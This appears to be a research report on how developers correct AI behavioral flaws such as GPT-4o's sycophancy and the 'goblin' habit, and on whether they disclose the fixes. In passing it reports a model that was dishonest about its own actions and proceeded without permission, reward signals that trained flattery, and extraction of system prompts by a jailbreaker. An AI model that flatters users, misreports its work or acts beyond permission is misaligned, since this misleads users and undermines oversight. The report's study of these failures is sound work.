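Further training is a slower way to change a model's behavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a chatbot model after its initial training. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or by other models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to prompts, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The signals measure such things as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether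 users like it. To correct a flaw, the developer can add or remove a signal or change how much each one counts, then train and test the model again. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year.

Because training changes the weights, one behavior can improve while another gets worse. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report about a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The model was less lazy than before, but it had become worse in two other ways. It wasn't always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Pearl's article doesn't establish whether training against laziness made the model too eager to finish.

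Outsiders can often see that a newly trained version exists. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is a public safety report, dated October 7, on an update to two models, with sections on hallucinations, deceptive interactions with users and cases that users had flagged. Even with such a report, outsiders can't see for themselves which rewards the developer changed.

A developer can also remove examples of the unwanted behavior from its training data. This doesn't change models already trained on them, and outsiders normally can't see the removal.

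| Type of fix | What changes | Time to take effect | Main risks | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | Hours | Worse results on other tasks; the tendency stays in the weights | The new wording, if the developer publishes it or someone extracts it |
| Input or output filter | Which messages and responses get through | Probably hours, longer if the filter itself needs training | Harmless content doesn't get through | Refusals, and differences between products |
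| Routing | Which model answers | Probably hours | Slower or weaker answers; the original model keeps the flaw | Perhaps a change of style |
| Rollback | The whole model version | About a day for GPT-4o | Loss of the update's improvements; the older version may share the flaw | A change in behavior, and any announcement |
| Further training | The weights | Weeks to months | New flaws elsewhere | A new version, sometimes with a safety report |
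| Filtered training data | What the next model learns from | The next model's release | No help for models already in training | Normally nothing |

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

OpenAI used several of these methods on GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI's first statement about the April update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes it as an attempt to make the model's default personality more intuitive. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a longer account on May 2, OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

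Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for 20%, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the split is 60% to 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. Training then favors flattery, even though neither answer's score on either signal has changed.

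OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make the sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory broadly increased it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. Their article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports more bluntly that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked.

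OpenAI tested the update before launch, but its deployment process included no test for sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, looked good in areas such as mathematics, coding and general chat. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small share of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. This test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses, and usage. The new reward signal had taught the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a test that counted them was likely to make the flattery look like an improvement.

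People came closer to catching the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the version, known internally as HH, was too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although the company had been discussing the risk for some time. According to both accounts, OpenAI launched the model because users in the A/B test liked it. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

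OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it on Friday. Users complained right away, and by Sunday the company had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it edited the system prompt. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI didn't publish the two system prompts, but a well-known jailbreaker had extracted both, and the software developer Willison (2025) put them side by side in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The old prompt included instructions to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user’s vibe". The new one included instructions to be warm but honest and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

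OpenAI confirmed that the line about matching the user's vibe wasn't the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, pointed out that the April update had also introduced new weights. Anyone comparing the prompts would still naturally suspect the line. Before OpenAI confirmed this, one of its employees had encouraged that suspicion by writing that the original system message had had unintended effects and that the company had found "an antidote". The new wording was a temporary fix during the rollback.

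Accounts conflict about which version of GPT-4o OpenAI restored in the rollback. OpenAI wrote only that it was the previous version. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it was the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-11-20. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was a version from late March 2025, known internally as GG. Their account is more likely to be right, because it draws on interviews with staff and better fits the word "previous".

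If they are right, the rollback only partly fixed the flaw, because GG also flattered people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't want to roll back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The fixes that followed took months. OpenAI announced plans to revise its training, system prompts and guardrails, promised to announce even subtle updates, and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and personality. Its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with that last commitment. GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI said an October update helped the model recognize distress. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit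 Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Some users complained that the new model was colder, and OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

### The goblin habit

OpenAI's next well-documented behavioral flaw was mostly harmless. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the pattern through several generations of models, using data that outsiders don't have.

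OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this very alarming at the time.

Mentions of creatures rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could select this personality, and its system prompt told the model to be playful with language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a response with Nerdy contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response without it.

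The system prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its programming agent, to compare training responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style unintentionally tended to give higher scores to the responses that mentioned the creatures.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet goblins became more common both with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. OpenAI's explanation is that a habit learned in one setting can spread to others, especially when developers reuse the model's own responses as training examples. The model produces a few more goblins, some of those responses are used in the next round of training, and the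 model learns from them to produce more still.

OpenAI has strong evidence that the reward encouraged mentions of goblins. The company also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so the feedback loop is plausible. But OpenAI didn't measure how much of the spread came from the loop and how much from the original reward.

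In mid-March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblin mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. OpenAI also removed the reward from its training process and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison.

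When employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the model mentioning goblins and other creatures, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature, unless it is clearly relevant to the user's request (Willison, 2026). Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'* relays an Ars Technica report that the ban appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words. Outsiders could read the prompt because OpenAI had published the code of Codex's command-line version. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* recounts that the instruction became public before OpenAI explained it.

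In the meantime, people guessed at the cause. In *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a user of the forum LessWrong describes about an hour of tests on five GPT models, with and without the Codex prompt. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also did not mention goblins in ten answers to a question about fantasy and adventure. The user took this as evidence against reward training as the cause of the habit, and leaned toward a weak effect of coding personas. However, OpenAI's account points to the reward. The tests probably missed the habit because it appeared in metaphors, which don't fit in one-word answers. LM Arena, a site that compares chatbots, had found the pattern in its much larger body of ordinary traffic.

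Another of the user's results shows how much a system prompt can change a model's answers. When asked whether goblins are good or bad, GPT-5.5 chose "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. The ban may not have caused this change, because the Codex prompt contains many other instructions, but OpenAI probably did not intend to improve the model's opinion of goblins.

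### What a prompt edit leaves behind

The goblin instruction reduced the habit in Codex without removing it from GPT-5.5. The instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model learned about goblins during training is still there. OpenAI made this unusually easy to see by publishing a command for people who wanted to "let the creatures run free". The command deletes every line containing the word "goblins" from the model's instructions and then starts Codex with the rest.

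Whether a developer changes the system prompt or the training rewards matters more for a dangerous flaw than for a silly one. A line against sycophancy in a chatbot's system prompt doesn't reach API customers who write their own prompts, and it may lose some of its influence in a long conversation, where it is one instruction among thousands of words. *When AI guardrails backfire* suggests that OpenAI repeated the goblin ban because its engineers didn't expect a single mention to be enough. That is a guess about their motives, but a model can fail to follow an instruction. Changing the rewards can weaken the tendency itself.

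One flaw can also have several fix dates, depending on the product and the version. For users of the Nerdy personality, the most important date is mid-March 2026, when OpenAI retired it. For users of GPT-5.5 in Codex, it is the day in spring when OpenAI added the instruction. OpenAI mentions that instruction only for Codex, so there was no fix date to record for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT as of April 29, when the company published its account.

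## Why developers fix behavior without announcing it

On May 2, 2025, OpenAI wrote that it hadn't proactively announced the April update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it expected the update to be "fairly subtle". It also admitted that it had put too little information about the changes in its release notes.

OpenAI's explanation is good evidence because the company was admitting a mistake, but it explains a silent update, not a silent fix. The April update introduced the flattery, and OpenAI announced its reversal. The explanation still suggests how silent fixes could happen. If a company decides what to announce by how much it expects users to notice, it will probably stay quiet about small corrections too. OpenAI concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised to list known limitations when it announces updates.

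Microsoft gave a different reason for not issuing a CVE for the gap in Copilot's audit log. It said customers did not need to take any action. Other arguments for silence come mainly from researchers or from software security practice. They may be sound, but there is less evidence that they have influenced any particular developer.

### Practical arguments for silence

Developers change hosted models often and put many changes into each release, so a notice for every change would be tedious to write and read. But a developer that tests its changes separately, as OpenAI does, presumably knows what each one is for and could list those meant to correct a flaw. When OpenAI's chatbot began flattering users in April 2025, such a list would have given them a date and some possible causes, though it wouldn't have predicted the flattery.

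A fix may make a behavioral flaw rarer without eliminating it, so a developer that announces one may look dishonest as soon as somebody posts a new example. The developer could instead report how often the flaw occurs. If it ran the same 1,000 test conversations before and after a change and found flattery in 200 of them, then in 20, it could report a fall from 20% to 2% without claiming that the flaw is gone. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points on the first figure and 0.9 on the second, so chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. OpenAI published rates of this kind for its models' mentions of goblins. Flattery is harder to count, and the developer would also have to publish its test questions and its definition of flattery.

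Cattell and colleagues also mention redefining the model's purpose as a possible remedy. Under their definition of a flaw, a developer could then stop a behavior from counting as a flaw without changing the behavior. Users could not tell this from a repair unless the developer published what it had changed.

Microsoft's argument that customers don't need to act is strongest when a flaw has no lasting effects. If a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking a medication, a later rollback doesn't correct the advice that person already received. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that an auditor certified as unbiased but that later turns out to be biased against a group the auditor hadn't examined. They argue that members of the group, and other users, need to know so they can change how they use the model.

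In a letter of December 9, 2025, to 13 AI companies, state Attorneys General (2025) asked developers to notify users directly if they had been exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional outputs. This would be a large job. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technologists at US enforcement agencies, cites OpenAI's estimate that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of those who used it in late April 2025 had probably made only harmless requests. Labeling conversations from the affected days would alarm users less than emailing all of them, but people who never reopened those conversations would not see the label.

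Developers have a better reason for secrecy when people are trying to get around a safeguard. If a developer describes exactly which prompts its new filter catches, attackers can try variations. In ordinary software security, the usual practice is to delay disclosure until the fix is ready. That works less well for jailbreaks, because a fix may stop one wording but not similar ones, so it is unclear when the delay should end.

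A developer can disclose a flaw without disclosing everything about its defense. Cattell and colleagues discuss a weakness in Proofpoint's email-security system that let an attacker use the system's classification scores to build a copy of its model. The remedy involved giving out less information, but the weakness still received a public CVE record. A notice about a jailbreak could also give the affected model, the dates and the kind of harm, and leave out the prompts. When the flaw is simply that a model flatters users, no attacker is involved, so the argument for keeping details from attackers hardly applies.

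Finally, too many notices could bury the important ones. The obvious solution is a severity threshold, and parts of the Attorneys General's letter suggest something similar. They ask for a public timeline for responding to incidents, such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs, but only for summary statistics on complaints about sycophancy. A threshold's weakness is that the developer usually decides which flaws exceed it, as Microsoft did with the audit-log flaw.

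### Reputation and competition

Critics tend to suspect less innocent motives, such as not wanting to publicize that a product flattered people who had delusions, especially if competitors say nothing about similar problems. This is plausible, but most of the public evidence is about why developers release flattering models, not why they fix them quietly.

The Georgetown brief argues that AI companies have an incentive to make products that users enjoy, and that agreeable answers are one way to do it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on June 1, goes further and describes sycophancy as a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". It says this gave OpenAI training data and sold subscriptions. As evidence, it cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often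 as "no". The analysis shows that ChatGPT was agreeable, but not that OpenAI intended to manipulate anyone. OpenAI says the April 2025 behavior was unintended.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that Sam Altman, facing competition from other AI companies, overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing of GPT-4o into a week. If true, this would help explain why OpenAI missed flaws before launch, but not why a developer stayed silent after fixing one.

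Florida's complaint alleges that OpenAI and Altman "take no effort to make the public aware" of ChatGPT's dangers. That is hard to reconcile with the two accounts OpenAI published within days of the GPT-4o rollback, the second of which warned about emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. The Georgetown brief makes the narrower and better-supported criticism that, by July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not separately arranged for outsiders to verify them. The brief also asks how OpenAI had informed users who received the flattering responses.

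OpenAI was much more forthcoming about goblins in 2026, but the contrast is weak evidence of a concern for reputation. Goblins are a much less embarrassing subject than delusions, but they are also much easier to study, since a developer can search for the word "goblin" but not for undeserved praise.

Cattell and colleagues warn that a published report can look damning without revealing a real flaw, and so damage trust in a system that works well. A developer might reasonably fear that the public would misread its own notices in the same way. Stating how often the behavior occurs would help, because it shows readers whether an alarming example is typical.

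### Repairs as evidence in court

Legal exposure gives developers a more specific reason to repair a flaw and say little about it. Justia's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* reproduces the US federal rule on repairs and other measures that would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely. A plaintiff can't use evidence of such a measure to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The idea is that companies might hesitate to make products safer if juries could treat every improvement as an admission of fault.

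*Limiting Limited Liability* (McQuillan, 2023) describes how far the legal protection for later safety fixes can reach. Denise Chlopek used a cooling device continuously after foot surgery, and it permanently damaged the tissue around her toe. The manufacturer later changed the label to warn against using the device for more than twelve hours a day. Chlopek wanted the jury to hear about the new label, but the trial court excluded that evidence and the appeals court agreed. The change qualified for exclusion because it made injury less likely, whatever the manufacturer's motive.

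Other courts read the rule more narrowly. In a case about surgical mesh, a federal court in Ohio required a causal connection between the injury and the later measure. Under that reading, a silent fix might be harder to protect. A developer that describes an update only as "a more natural tone" may need its internal records to show that the update was connected to the plaintiff's injury.

The rule has two other limits that matter for AI models. A court may admit evidence of a repair for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the defendant disputes it. The rule also covers only changes made after the event that caused the injury, according to a committee note in Justia's *2010 US Code* (2010). Suppose GPT-4o's flattery harmed one person on April 26, 2025, and a flaw left in the restored version harmed another in June. The rule would normally stop the first person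 from using the rollback to prove a defect, because the rollback came after that injury. It wouldn't stop the second person, who was injured after the rollback, from using it, perhaps to show that OpenAI already knew about the danger.

The rule protects "measures" and doesn't mention a company's explanation of them. *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures; Notification of Defect* of the Texas Rules of Evidence makes this distinction explicit. It protects repairs in the same way but makes a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser admissible to prove the defect. It is unclear whether this would apply to a blog post about a chatbot that many people use for free, but the provision shows that a notice can carry a legal risk that the repair doesn't.

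OpenAI's public statements about sycophancy gave its opponents material to quote. In their 2025 letter, the Attorneys General cited its May 2 account as an admission that unintended sycophancy can raise safety concerns. The Lines complaint quotes another OpenAI statement, that GPT-4o had skewed toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses, and introduces it with the words "OpenAI later admitted". Florida's complaint also quotes that statement, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*.

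### The duty to warn

Developers also face legal risk if they stay silent. The Attorneys General told the 13 companies that their states' laws require them to warn users of applicable risks and to avoid unfair or deceptive practices. This is the prosecutors' position, and courts may not accept all of it. Private plaintiffs make similar arguments. The Lines complaint includes failure-to-warn claims, and Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes such claims under both negligence and strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.

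A notice can therefore both help and hurt the company that publishes it. Anyone GPT-4o had harmed on April 26 could use OpenAI's May 2 account as an admission. The same account was a warning to people still relying in mid-May on advice from late April, but only if they happened to read OpenAI's blog. Lawyers will want to publish less if they think mostly about past injuries, and more if they think about future ones.

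Staying silent about a fix also doesn't keep a developer's records from investigators, and the developer may still have to hand over messages in which its staff discussed the fix. On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that the investigators wanted details about sycophancy, among other subjects. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

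The amounts at stake are large. On October 14, 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarize the main charge as making unfounded safety claims about harmful products. The suits also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to increase engagement. California's attorney general also sued, according to a November 17 Scripps News report, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). For comparison, Meta had agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

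Fortune also notes that all the allegations in the October suits may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. So a developer can face claims over behavior it believes it has already corrected. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children and would keep improving them, while the states said it was far from clear that the current version was less dangerous. A dated record of fixes, with test results, would give both sides better evidence.

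Developers have a well-documented legal incentive to say little, but the evidence that OpenAI or any other developer has kept quiet about a particular fix for fear of lawsuits is circumstantial at best. The October suits came almost 18 months after the GPT-4o update and mainly allege misleading safety claims. OpenAI also published its most quotable admissions voluntarily.

### Silent patches in open-source software

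Developers of ordinary software also fix flaws quietly, sometimes for good reasons. In an open-source project, anyone can see each change to the code. *Fixseeker* (2025), which presents a tool for detecting silent fixes, explains that guidelines for coordinated disclosure recommend omitting any mention of security from the message that accompanies a change. If the message said "fixes a hole that lets strangers read passwords", attackers would know where to look before most users had installed the new version.

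Fixing a flaw quietly doesn't always hide it from attackers. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) studies the Firefox browser, whose developers put security fixes into the public code before announcing the vulnerabilities or releasing the update. Attackers had previously identified undisclosed vulnerabilities from bug numbers in the descriptions of the fixes. Even without those numbers, a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the changed code.

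*Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* (2023) reports that maintainers fix more than half of open-source vulnerabilities silently, and that the silently fixed ones reach the main public databases very late or never. Some maintainers don't realize that the bug they are fixing affects security. Others see some benefit in saying nothing.

Briefly delaying the announcement helps users who update promptly, because they get the fix before attackers hear about the flaw. If the silence continues, users who update late or have built the old code into their own products bear most of the risk. They see a routine update and have no particular reason to hurry, while an attacker who has read the change knows about a flaw they haven't heard of.

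Publicity can also make the developer act sooner. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of how open-source projects handle security patches in secret, cites earlier research that found instant disclosure led vendors to release a fix 35 days sooner. But instant disclosure also gives attackers time to exploit the flaw before a fix is released.

The comparison with AI is weaker when a developer hosts its own model. ChatGPT users didn't have to install anything to get OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o, and attackers couldn't compare the old and new weights because OpenAI hadn't published either. Once such a rollout ends, the best security argument for silence, that users need time to update, mostly stops applying. So does the best argument for an urgent notice, that people are still running the flawed version. People who acted on the old version's answers and researchers who used it in their work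 still have a reason to want a notice.

Not everyone who uses a hosted model gets every fix at once. API customers can miss a fix to the system prompt, and companies that stay on an older snapshot keep its flaws until they switch. As with old software, the developer can't replace a copy of a model's weights that someone has downloaded, and that person won't know to replace it unless somebody tells them.

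## Which versions were affected and when they were fixed

To reconstruct a fix, an outsider needs to know which version had the flaw, which version replaced it and when. Developers publish many documents that could contain these facts, but most describe new models, and changes to models already in use get much less attention.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, a set of 29 questions about what developers disclose once a model is in use. They applied it to nine developers that offer models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven companies that host models, including AWS Bedrock and Together AI, on four separate questions.

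One person did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and saved the source, date and exact passage behind each score. A co-author then checked for scores that the evidence didn't support and for similar evidence that had been scored differently. This audit probably caught some mistakes, but the co-author didn't score the developers independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would disagree.

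On average, the developers got 16.4 of 37 possible points, or 44.4%. OpenAI got the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). The answers to individual questions are more useful for reconstructing fixes:

| What outsiders can find | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A documented name that always refers to the same version | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the version behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
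| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Descriptions of changes in a version's behavior | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Safety-relevant changes, marked as such | 2 of 9 |
| The dated snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Chatbot updates in the changelog for API customers | 1 of 7 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to match an API response to a published evaluation | 0 of 9 |

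Most changelogs cover launches and prices. Fewer than half of the developers also document changes in behavior. Abraham and Bucknall count four in the text but three in the score printed beside it, and their appendix doesn't resolve the discrepancy because it includes the question but not each developer's score. Only two developers mark the changes that matter for safety, such as a change in what the model refuses to do. Readers of the other changelogs have to guess which entries describe fixes.

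Chatbots are especially hard to trace. The scorecard covers chatbots from seven of the nine developers, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot runs on. Someone who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT can report the date and the model name shown in the menu, but can't look up which snapshot produced it. Only Mistral includes chatbot updates in its changelog for API customers.

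The average score is a poor measure of how well developers document fixes, because up to 9 of the 37 points depend on how much notice a developer gives before retiring a model and how long it supports one. Those policies matter to customers but have little to do with whether anyone can find out that a model used to flatter people. Meta's low score may also be partly due to its API being in limited preview for part of the study, which kept the rater from checking some answers directly.

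The scorecard measures disclosure, not how often developers fix things. A developer that never changed its models and one that quietly corrected a flaw every week could both get zero for describing changes in behavior. Abraham and Bucknall caution that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. They suggest later work could compare the number of changes developers make with the number they document, but that would require monitoring the models continuously.

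### Linking a tested model to a running one

Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, but outsiders can't connect the results to the model they are using. This missing connection, rather than a lack of testing, is the main problem. Abraham and Bucknall call the connection a *chain of custody*, by analogy with the records that show who has handled a piece of evidence.

Public documents don't show exactly which version of GPT-5 OpenAI tested for safety. The system card, a 40-page report on those tests, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers can request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card doesn't link either label to that name. If a researcher repeats one of the card's tests on the snapshot and gets a worse result, they can't tell whether OpenAI changed the model after testing it or the snapshot was a different version from the start.

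The same gap makes fixes hard to trace. If a later system card reports that a model deceives users less often, a company using the API needs to know whether its chosen snapshot includes the improvement, which a result for a whole family of models doesn't show.

Anthropic comes closest to letting customers match published test results to the version they use. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released snapshot, and customers can request that snapshot by name. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust that the model they get under that name is the one Anthropic tested, with the same system prompt and filters.

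The hosting company Replicate addresses part of this problem by identifying each version with a *content hash*, a code computed from the version's contents that changes when they do. A researcher can record the hash during a test and later request exactly the same version. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a similar audit of 13 developers and hosting companies, also found none whose public documents provided a complete chain of custody.

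Aliases cause a different problem because the model behind the name can change. According to DeepSeek's release notes, the name deepseek-chat covered ten releases over nineteen months. A company that put that name in its software in May 2024 would have had the model replaced about every two months without changing its own code. To work out from DeepSeek's notes which release had produced a bad answer, the company would need to have recorded the date of the answer as well as the model name. Google and Anthropic also offer aliases that move to newer versions, and both document the practice.

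A hosting company can also keep offering a version after its developer has retired it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it for another eleven months. So if a developer fixes a flaw by replacing the model, the fix date can depend on which company a customer uses to access it.

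By Abraham and Bucknall's count, six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict customers from testing models themselves. Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking. The other five ban using their services to build competing products, which a company could interpret as covering some tests. Cohere had the second-highest score on the scorecard, so a developer can publish a lot about its models and still limit outside checks.

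### What developers publish about changes

Release notes are the most obvious place to look for a fix because they are dated, but their level of detail varies. An August 2024 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* opened with the joke "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and then announced an update to GPT-4o that users tended to prefer. OpenAI wrote that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such changes was still a research problem. That is a reasonable excuse for describing a general improvement vaguely, but it is less convincing when a developer changes a model to correct one particular behavior, because the developer must already have some description of that behavior.

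System prompts can be more revealing. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for Claude's web and mobile apps, and xAI has published prompts for its chatbot, Grok. A reader can compare two dated versions to see roughly when a new instruction appeared. But the prompts don't normally explain why the developer added it, and they don't show changes to the model's weights.

System cards used to accompany mainly new models, but OpenAI now also writes them for some updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum about an update to GPT-6 Luna on October 29, 2026. The card for GPT-6 Astra also includes a dated list of corrections. On September 22, 2026, for example, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of health-related answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. A similar list of corrections to the model's behavior would come close to a series of advisories.

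OpenAI's *Changelog* for API customers also has a suitable format for such a list. Each entry has a date and tags for the models and parts of the API it concerns. If OpenAI added the fixes, customers could search for them by tag, as they can for new features.

A dated notice is still ambiguous when two versions share a name. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced on August 6 that the company had updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode. The GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and in ChatGPT's Work mode did not change. The accompanying system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the two by release month, as the July and August versions. A user reporting that "GPT-5.6 Sol" had made something up would need to say which product they were using and when.

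### OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates

In its May 2, 2025, account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI commits to communicating updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explaining their known limitations. Near the end, however, it promises only to "try to communicate" subtle changes that can meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT.

OpenAI finished rolling out the flattering version of GPT-4o on April 25. In that day's release notes, it wrote that "subtle changes" had made the model better at "guiding conversations toward productive outcomes". Readers of that entry would have had little reason to look for flattery. Four days later, OpenAI announced in another entry that it had reversed the update because of sycophancy.

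On May 12, OpenAI announced a very small edit to GPT-4o's instructions so that the model would use the image generator when someone asked for a picture. On June 6, it announced that it was rolling back an o4-mini update it had deployed less than a week earlier to improve the length of responses, after automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags. But the release notes have no entry for the original o4-mini deployment, so their readers learned of the update only when OpenAI withdrew it. The rollback notice also doesn't explain what kind of content set off the flags.

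A similar delay occurred in 2026. On January 10, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question at two of its settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also accidentally reduced the time at a third setting, Extended. The notes cover this in an entry dated February 4, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. For up to 25 days, people who had chosen Extended for difficult work got less thinking than they asked for.

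The February entry is otherwise one of the most complete in the notes. It identifies the model and the setting, explains the mistake and gives both dates, but it omits the size of the reduction and any estimate of how much worse the answers were. OpenAI also wrote that it adjusts default thinking times "periodically", but the model release notes through August 2026 list no other such adjustment. OpenAI may well have made others that it didn't list there.

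For changes to tone and style, OpenAI has mostly kept its promise to announce updates, though it often doesn't name the flaw. In February 2026 it announced that GPT-5.2 Instant would be "more measured and grounded in tone". This suggests that the earlier tone was neither, but a reader can't tell whether the model had been flattering people, exaggerating or doing something else. The August announcement about GPT-5.6 Sol is a little clearer, listing as an improvement that the model "offers a helpful correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful", which sounds like a remedy for sycophancy.

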